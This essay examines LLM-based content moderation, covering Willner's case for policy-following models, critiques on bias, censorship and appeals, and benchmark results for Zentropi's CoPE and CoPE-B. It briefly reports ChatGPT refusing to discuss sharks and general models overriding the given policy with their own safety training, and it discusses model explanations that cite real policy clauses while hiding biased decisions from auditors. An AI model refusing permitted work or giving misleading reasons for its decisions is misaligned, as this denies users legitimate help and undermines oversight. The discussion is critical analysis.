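A fixed bias can also do more harm than a varying one. A user whom one moderator treats unfairly may get a fairer moderator next time, but a model is likely to repeat the same mistake, perhaps on many platforms at once. Wisniak calls this danger an "algorithmic monoculture". In *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (Hendrix 2025), she gives the example of a developer whose model treats pro-Palestinian posts as extremist. Every platform that built on the model would inherit the error unless the platform specifically corrected it.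 A detailed policy should counteract some of this, though general models vary in how closely they follow one. Willner is right that a stable bias is easier to find, but users benefit only if someone looks for it and the platform acts on what they find.

Willner didn't think it mattered, for moderation, whether a model truly reasoned when it explained a label, because a policy writer could still use its "reason-shaped answers" to find and fix a confusing sentence. He recalled asking a model to justify a label he thought was wrong. He found its answer closer to the policy text than his own reasoning was, and changed his mind.

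Willner could check the reasons a model gave against the policy, whether or not they described how it had reached its answer. But he also wanted platforms to store these reasons to meet legal demands for explanations, and Just Security hoped that outsiders could use them to audit moderation. An auditor needs to know what influenced the decision. If a model flagged posts in a minority dialect more readily, but cited a real clause on harassment each time, every explanation might look acceptable on its own and the auditor would miss the pattern.

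Wisniak warns that a model's explanations may misrepresent both its decision and the policy, and Huang notes that they can be both convincing and misleading. A reason written after the label cannot have affected it, while one written before can, but may still leave out something important. Rather than rely on explanations, an auditor would do better to rewrite the same post in standard English, or delete the clause the model cited, and see whether the label changes.

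### Censorship

Willner conceded almost all of this objection. He said the technology sorts content into piles regardless of what the piles are for, and that it would be useful for censorship and surveillance. He expected some governments to try to write platforms' prompts into law, which he thought was a bad idea. When a questioner asked how moderation differed from censorship, Willner said the techniques overlapped and the difference lay in who used them, noting that Zuckerberg has no prisons.

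An article in Just Security described how India's governing party could use a faster tool to silence Muslim critics, and how censors in China, Russia and Iran could do the same. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes a 2025 joint declaration by free-expression officials of the United Nations and three regional bodies, who warned that AI moderation can lead to over-removal and censorship.

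The danger comes from the feature Willner valued most, the ability to change a policy quickly. A government that wants a platform to suppress a new topic now has to wait while the platform retrains its moderators, some of whom may object or talk to journalists. With a model, the platform could add a paragraph to a prompt the same day. Regional standards would make this easier still, because a government could demand changes to the policy for its own country. Publishing the prompts would help outsiders notice such changes, but it would also help spammers and abusers work around the rules.

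### Who has the right to settle a hard case

A University of Toronto law professor who was sympathetic to the proposal challenged the distinction between values and classification. Courts constantly apply broad rules to particular facts, and in the professor's view they make value judgments throughout. People disagree about the result because there is no correct answer to discover. A court settles the question for a time, and people accept its answer as long as they consider its procedure legitimate. A model could settle questions too, but a platform would still have to show why its users should accept the answers.

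Willner agreed that legitimacy was a problem and that values and implementation were not fully separate. He maintained that following instructions is partly a technical task, which an organisation can do well or badly, and that platforms do it badly. Detailed internal policies leave less to judgment than the published versions. He thought court procedures could not cope with the volume of posts. He suggested that AI might help gather many people's views on what the rules should be, but said this was outside his expertise.

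The concession weakens his argument more than he allowed. The moderators in India had a different view of which images were sexually explicit; they had not misread the rule. Facebook could end the disagreement with a longer definition, which a model would then apply more evenly, but someone at Facebook would first have to decide whose view counted. Some of the problems Willner called failures of classification were disputes over values that the policy had not settled.

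He was less sure how to involve the public in those decisions. When later asked who would set the rules, he said that platforms could seek agreement on broad principles, but that abusers adapt too quickly for anyone to consult the public on each change of wording. But the wording can decide what a platform allows, as the gap in the January essay's hate-speech policy showed.

Huang develops the professor's objection into a different standard for judging moderation. Researchers usually measure how often a model is right, even though informed people often disagree about what the right decision is. Of 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024, 26 drew dissents and seven ended five to four. Huang therefore separates easy cases, in which users want a correct, quick and open decision, from hard ones, in which the facts are complicated or the rules are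 vague or conflict. In hard cases, Huang argues, a platform earns acceptance by giving good reasons and letting the people affected take part.

He concludes that LLMs would be more useful for picking out hard cases, explaining decisions, finding background for human reviewers and gathering input from users than for making moderation more accurate. Experts are better at hard cases, and conventional classifiers are faster and cheaper at easy ones. To pick out hard cases, a platform could, for example, send a post to an expert whenever a model and a moderator disagreed about it.

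Huang's argument depends partly on the state of the technology in 2024. It relies on OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with trained moderators, and on costs and delays that a smaller model could reduce. Huang also recommends LLMs as explainers while warning that their explanations mislead, which is somewhat inconsistent. The larger difficulty is telling easy cases from hard ones. Huang gives child sexual abuse material as an example of content that usually needs little context, but Willner's twelve colleagues could not agree on this subject. A platform that classed the whole subject as easy would send many disputed images through the fast process.

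Still, Huang's framework leaves room for Willner's main concern, because he counts consistency and the fair distribution of errors as parts of accuracy across a whole system. Users have good reason to resent a process that removes one post and leaves up an identical one, however carefully the platform explains its decisions. Better classification would remove that grievance, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the rule itself is wrong.

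### Whether users accept it

The evidence on whether users trust automated moderation is mixed. Matthew Katsaros, who studies social media governance at Yale Law School, described a "trust deficit" at the 2025 Stanford conference. According to Bernard, Katsaros cited several studies since 2022 in which people trusted automated moderation less than human moderation, although not all of them involved LLMs. In his own team's experiments, participants played users whose posts had been removed. They rated LLMs below humans as moderators, but LLMs built trust when they explained a decision and talked the user through the policy. This supports Huang's view of where the models are most useful.

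Other experiments make the deficit less certain. *When AI moderates online content* reports that 676 participants, judging decisions about hate speech and suicidal thoughts, trusted AI as much as human moderators. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan and colleagues, 2022), a survey experiment with American Facebook users, found that people considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms, but that whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. If that holds generally, changing the moderator will do little to satisfy users who have lost a dispute.

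These studies measure whether people accept a process, which is only part of the Toronto professor's question. Users might trust a friendly chatbot that explained an unfair rule well. One moderation professional interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that work on making moderation effective often has little to do with work on how people perceive it.

### Human review

Wisniak is concerned with users' rights as well as their trust. ECNL reviewed more than 200 academic papers for the project and consulted Willner, among others. Wisniak concludes that LLMs are most promising in supporting roles, such as sorting simple cases, offering moderators a second opinion and helping users to appeal. She considers automatic removal still too risky, because wrongful removals and missed violations both fall most heavily on marginalised groups. She cites a 2024 test in which an LLM passed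 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke the rules.

That test is old for this field, and a low catch rate is more a reason to worry about missed abuse than about wrongful removal. Some of the other harms in the report are informed predictions. Wisniak told Hendrix that much of the work was imagining possible harms and asking engineers whether they were plausible. One prediction that deserves testing is that a model may misjudge protesters and investigative journalists when their speech matters most, because they often say things that are rare in its training data.

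Wisniak and Willner disagreed most directly about the law. She wanted governments to require human oversight and accessible appeals, and she opposed letting an LLM decide an appeal against an automated decision because the system could confirm its own mistakes. Willner thought European regulators were wrong to assume that a person would give a better or more satisfying answer. He expected models to do better than people on both counts before long, and said the law would probably have to change. He wanted people to supervise the system and to keep handling some decisions with AI assistance, but he would not name any category that a machine should never decide. He favored whichever method did the least harm to the people affected.

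That test can justify a machine's first decision more easily than its decision on an appeal. Someone who appeals may be disputing the rule itself or how the model generally interprets it, and running the same model again with the same policy is unlikely to help. A human reviewer with the authority to overrule the policy could help. Wisniak adds that when a platform rents its model from another company, it can be unclear which company is responsible for correcting an error.

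## From general models to a small specialised one

Willner and Chakrabarti ended their January 2024 guide with two problems that better policy writing could not fix: general models cost too much per decision and were too slow to judge a post before it appeared. They predicted a new generation of models that would specialise in interpreting content policies and could be "fast, cheap, and accurate". That March, in the talk that Iyer published, Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store. It gets you there, he said, but it is very expensive and most people don't have one.

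Willner and Chakrabarti were already trying to train smaller models at Stanford, which led to CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator. They reportedly had a version working by July 2024 and announced it that December. If that version used Gemma 2, the base model of the published version, they would have had to work quickly, because Google had released Gemma 2 only at the end of June. *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open safety tools, dates the public release to 20 July 2025. According to Bernard, Willner and Chakrabarti founded Zentropi after the Stanford research. Their paper on the model followed in December 2025.

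### What a decision costs

The *CoPE* paper says that a call to a model like GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, often costs cents. At one cent per call, a platform that checked a million posts a day would pay $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

The leading models of 2026 are much better, but using them this way costs about as much. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran several models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. One run cost $26 to $49 with Google's Gemini and $17 to $63 with OpenAI's GPT, depending on how much of the policy the researchers included. With the full policy of about 3,000 words, each post cost 1.2 to 1.6 cents. At that rate, the platform would pay $12,000 to $16,000 a day, although some of that is for processing images.

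CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds per decision on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. At 200 milliseconds each, one chip could make 432,000 decisions a day, so three could cover a million posts if they arrived evenly. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the three would cost $144 a day. However, CoPE gives a single yes or no for the policy it receives, so a platform that wanted separate answers on seven policies would need 17 chips, at about $800 a day. A general model could read all seven policies in one call, but on these assumptions it would still cost more than ten times as much.

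The case for CoPE's speed is less clear. The paper says that models slower than 100 milliseconds cannot support real-time filtering, but its figure for CoPE, "under 200" milliseconds, does not show that CoPE meets that standard. The paper gives this figure for the A100, while Willner's January 2026 article gives it for a consumer graphics card.

### Contradictory policies

CoPE has 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper puts this at about 1% of the size of the leading models, which must be an estimate, since OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2 to read a policy and a text and answer with just a 1 if the text matches the policy's criteria or a 0 if it doesn't.

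A conventional classifier learns what hate speech usually looks like. To keep CoPE from doing the same, the team trained it on the same texts many times under conflicting policies, a method they call Contradictory Example Training. Suppose one of the texts is "Belgians are terrible cooks", the remark that had no category in the January 2024 policy. One policy forbids any negative generalisation about a nationality, so the right answer is 1. Another forbids only calls for violence, so the answer is 0. A third is almost identical to the first but leaves nationality off its list of protected characteristics, so the answer is again 0. A model that applied one fixed definition of hate speech would give the same answer under all three policies and get at least one wrong.

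The team worked on seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, defined narrowly as incivility towards others in the conversation. For each area they wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five versions of each policy by removing a definition or subcategory, which gave 15 to 25 policies for each of those areas. According to ROOST, the training data had about 60,000 labels.

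Willner says leading models tend to classify content according to their own safety training, regardless of the policy. ChatGPT's early refusal to discuss sharks raised the same problem for his 2024 argument. Training a model on contradictory policies is a sensible response, because no single set of values fits all the answers. It requires a great many labels and policies clear enough to have one right answer.

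### Two wordings of each policy

The team produced the labels with a method they call Binocular Labeling:

1. A person writes a policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and people tidy the result.
3. SafetyKit, a commercial moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of texts under the rewritten policy and then under the original.
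4. People review only the texts whose two labels differ, and choose the label that better fits the original policy.
5. They revise the original where its wording caused trouble, and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

For example, the original policy might forbid wishing harm on a nationality, while Claude's version forbids hoping that something bad happens to people from a particular country. If SafetyKit passes "I hope the Belgians lose on Saturday" under the first wording and flags it under the second, a reviewer sees the mismatch, decides that losing a football match isn't harm, and adds a definition of harm to the policy. But if SafetyKit wrongly passes "May every Belgian meet a hungry bear" as a harmless joke under both wordings, no reviewer sees it, and the wrong label goes into the training data.

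This saves a lot of work and finds vague wording more systematically than OpenAI's 2023 loop, which used a small golden set. However, errors common to both wordings escape review. The paper defines a clear policy as one that independent human readers would apply in the same way, but the 0.9 threshold measures how consistently GPT-4 applies the two wordings. A policy could therefore pass even if GPT-4 misread both versions in the same way.

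The method also limits which rules CoPE can learn. The team left out rules that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true, which excluded misinformation from the start. They also accept that highly subjective categories, such as Willner's example of "this feels creepy", may never be clear enough.

### The results

The paper compares CoPE with GPT-4o, which received the policy as a prompt, and with two models trained on fixed lists of harms, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. These are the F1 scores:

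| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (own test set) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public test set) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | – | 0.52 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o in every row, which is impressive for a model that fits on one graphics card. The paper says the team tested all seven areas, but it gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales.

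On Ethos, the only row with labels from outside the project, CoPE's lead over Llama Guard falls from 17 points to one. This may be because Ethos uses a fairly ordinary notion of hate speech, which a fixed list of harms covers well, or because CoPE does best on labels made the same way as its training data. Probably both matter, but the paper's results aren't enough to separate their effects.

Most of the correct answers in the other rows began as SafetyKit's labels, so the scores partly measure how well CoPE learned to read policies the way SafetyKit does. GPT-4o caught only 17% of harassment violations, even though its close relation to GPT-4 might be expected to help it here too. Every item it flagged was right, and a result that lopsided suggests a problem with the labels, the policy or the prompt. The paper leaves open whether CoPE's weak score on harassment reflects inconsistent data.

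The team held back some texts and policies for testing, but the held-back policies were variations on the same themes as the training policies. The test therefore shows that CoPE can follow a new hate-speech policy that falls between the strictest and most permissive ones it was trained on, but not that it could enforce a film forum's rule against spoilers. The team tested only US English and did not check systematically whether CoPE treats demographic groups equally. Willner and Chakrabarti also sell access to the model, and SafetyKit and OpenAI gave the project in-kind support.

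CoPE also lacks the "reason-shaped answers" that Willner had valued in GPT-4, because it outputs only a single character. The paper lists explanations as future work. Until they are added, a policy writer who disagrees with one of its labels has to guess which words led to it or ask another model.

### Other small models

Other researchers had also found that small models could moderate content. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on 150,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, and found that these models outperformed much larger general ones. This supports the claim about size but not the claim about policies, because each model learned a community's standards from examples, as conventional classifiers do.

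In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely available models that read a developer's policy and reason about it before they answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller 21 billion, but each uses only a few billion at a time. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger model labelled content correctly under several policies at once in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI model scored 52.2%.

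Those numbers are lower than CoPE's F1 scores, but they come from a much stricter test, in which one wrong answer among several policies counts as a failure. Reasoning also takes time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle or fast-changing harms, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI also conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. So a platform with a stable rule and plenty of good labels may have little reason to switch.

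By 2026, more than one such model was available. Mistral, a French AI company, offers one with only 3 billion parameters, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Willner and Chakrabarti were right that specialised models would come and that they could be small.

### CoPE-B

Zentropi released its second model, CoPE-B, in May 2026. It has 25 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each piece of text. It can process 256,000 tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word), up from 8,000 for the first model. The full version needs a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it no longer runs on an ordinary computer. In ROOST's tests, decisions took comfortably less than a second on widely available chips, even with a long policy. This is useful outside evidence about speed, though it sets a looser limit than 200 milliseconds.

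Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reports an average F1 of 0.81 for the new model over all seven areas, against 0.80 for the first CoPE, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. It also gives the first CoPE's scores on violence (0.76) and drugs (0.68), which were missing from the 2025 paper. The first CoPE's score on hate speech falls to 0.81, from 0.91 in the 2025 paper, and its score on sexual content rises from 0.89 to 0.95. Zentropi had relabelled its test data, and changes this large are a reason not to make much of a lead of two or three points.

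The most informative comparison is with Gemma 4, the Google model on which Zentropi built CoPE-B. Gemma 4 averages 0.76 without Zentropi's training, so the training adds about five points. On toxicity, CoPE-B scores 0.80 and Gemma 4 scores 0.65, but on hate speech the gain is one point, and on drugs and sexual content Gemma 4 does better.

Toxicity is the area where Zentropi's definition differs most from the everyday meaning. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but only 41% of the items it flagged were violations, as if it were flagging rudeness in general. That fits Willner's claim that general models apply their existing definitions when a policy is unusual, and it's the best evidence that his training method does what he says. But CoPE-B had also been trained on other toxicity policies from the same team, so it may simply have learned how that team usually defines the word.

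CoPE-B's licence is also more permissive. The 2025 paper raised the concern that governments could use such a model for censorship, and suggested licences that prohibit mass surveillance. Zentropi released CoPE-B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no such prohibition, and only discourages surveillance in the documentation. The earlier restrictions would have been hard to enforce against a government, but by dropping them Zentropi gave up whatever legal means it had to prevent such use.

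### Independent tests

When CoPE-B was released, ROOST wrote that the field lacked reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that models that accept a user's own policy were even harder to compare. Several groups have since tried to measure how well models apply such policies, mostly with models other than CoPE-B.

Majumdar and colleagues included a version of Llama Guard, an older rival of CoPE, in their Bluesky test. On randomly chosen posts, it scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. This supports Zentropi's point that training on a fixed list of harms can make a model worse at following other people's rules. *SafePro* (2026) found a similar difference on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Given a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them, while a fixed-list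 model detected 10.9%.

The Bluesky test also shows how much harder moderation is on ordinary traffic, where only 2.7% of posts broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, but 0.60 on random ones. Of 27 violations in a thousand random posts, it caught about 18, and it wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged none but caught only about three violations. A larger version of Gemma 4 than the one behind CoPE-B scored 0.52 with no special training, so a platform can now get fairly close to the best paid models with a free one. Zentropi has not published a comparable test on random posts.

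Complicated policies are still difficult for language models. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave 15 models conversations between users and chatbots, with policies of about 20 rules each, and asked which rules had been broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54% of cases. That is consistent with high accuracy on each rule, since a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would do about as well. Real moderation policies are full of exceptions, and when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, the figure fell to 35.3%. It fell to 12.9% when the researchers also rewrote the policies around invented concepts. This last version tests most directly whether a model applies the written policy or relies on what it learned in training, so it is a natural test for CoPE.

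*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea behind contradictory training to testing image models. It keeps the picture the same, changes the policy, and checks whether the decision changes correctly. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two other fast models, Jev and Laya, which take written rules as input but return a choice or a score instead of text. Jev matched or beat specialised systems on several tests, including ones based on Reddit communities' rules and Facebook's hate-speech policy. It usually improved when it was also given similar past decisions. Adding past decisions often changed how much Laya flagged without making it better at telling good posts from bad. A platform therefore can't assume that a model will apply its rules well just because the model accepts them as input.

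### Use on real platforms

There is little public evidence that platforms rely on CoPE. ROOST has connected it to Coop, its free moderation tool, so platforms can act on posts when CoPE's score passes a chosen threshold. Quire's *Part 1* describes Zentropi working with an organisation called Vys to write a policy that the model could follow. Neither source reports how many posts CoPE has judged on a live service, or how often users successfully appealed. There is better evidence for the general approach. OpenAI uses it internally, and has used as much as 16% of its computing power for safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative.

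Zentropi advises existing customers that policy wording tuned for the first CoPE may not be the best for CoPE-B, and that old score thresholds don't carry over because the new model gives more confident scores. A platform therefore needs its own labelled examples to check the results each time it changes models.

In January 2026, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had let people create sexualised images of real people without their consent, Willner concluded that platforms which fail to stop this abuse have decided not to, because stopping it is no longer technically hard. He had used Zentropi to build a classifier for requests to undress someone in an existing photograph. It took about an hour, half for a first draft and half for difficult cases.

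Willner is probably right that a platform could catch the more obvious requests, many of which use words like "strip" or "undress". But his experiment is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy. He gives no error rates, and says he tested it only on examples from X and expects it to do somewhat worse elsewhere. He also says it handles requests in several languages, although ROOST warns that CoPE gets significantly worse outside US English. X could have settled these doubts fairly cheaply by running the classifier on a sample of its own traffic and having people check what it flagged and what it missed.
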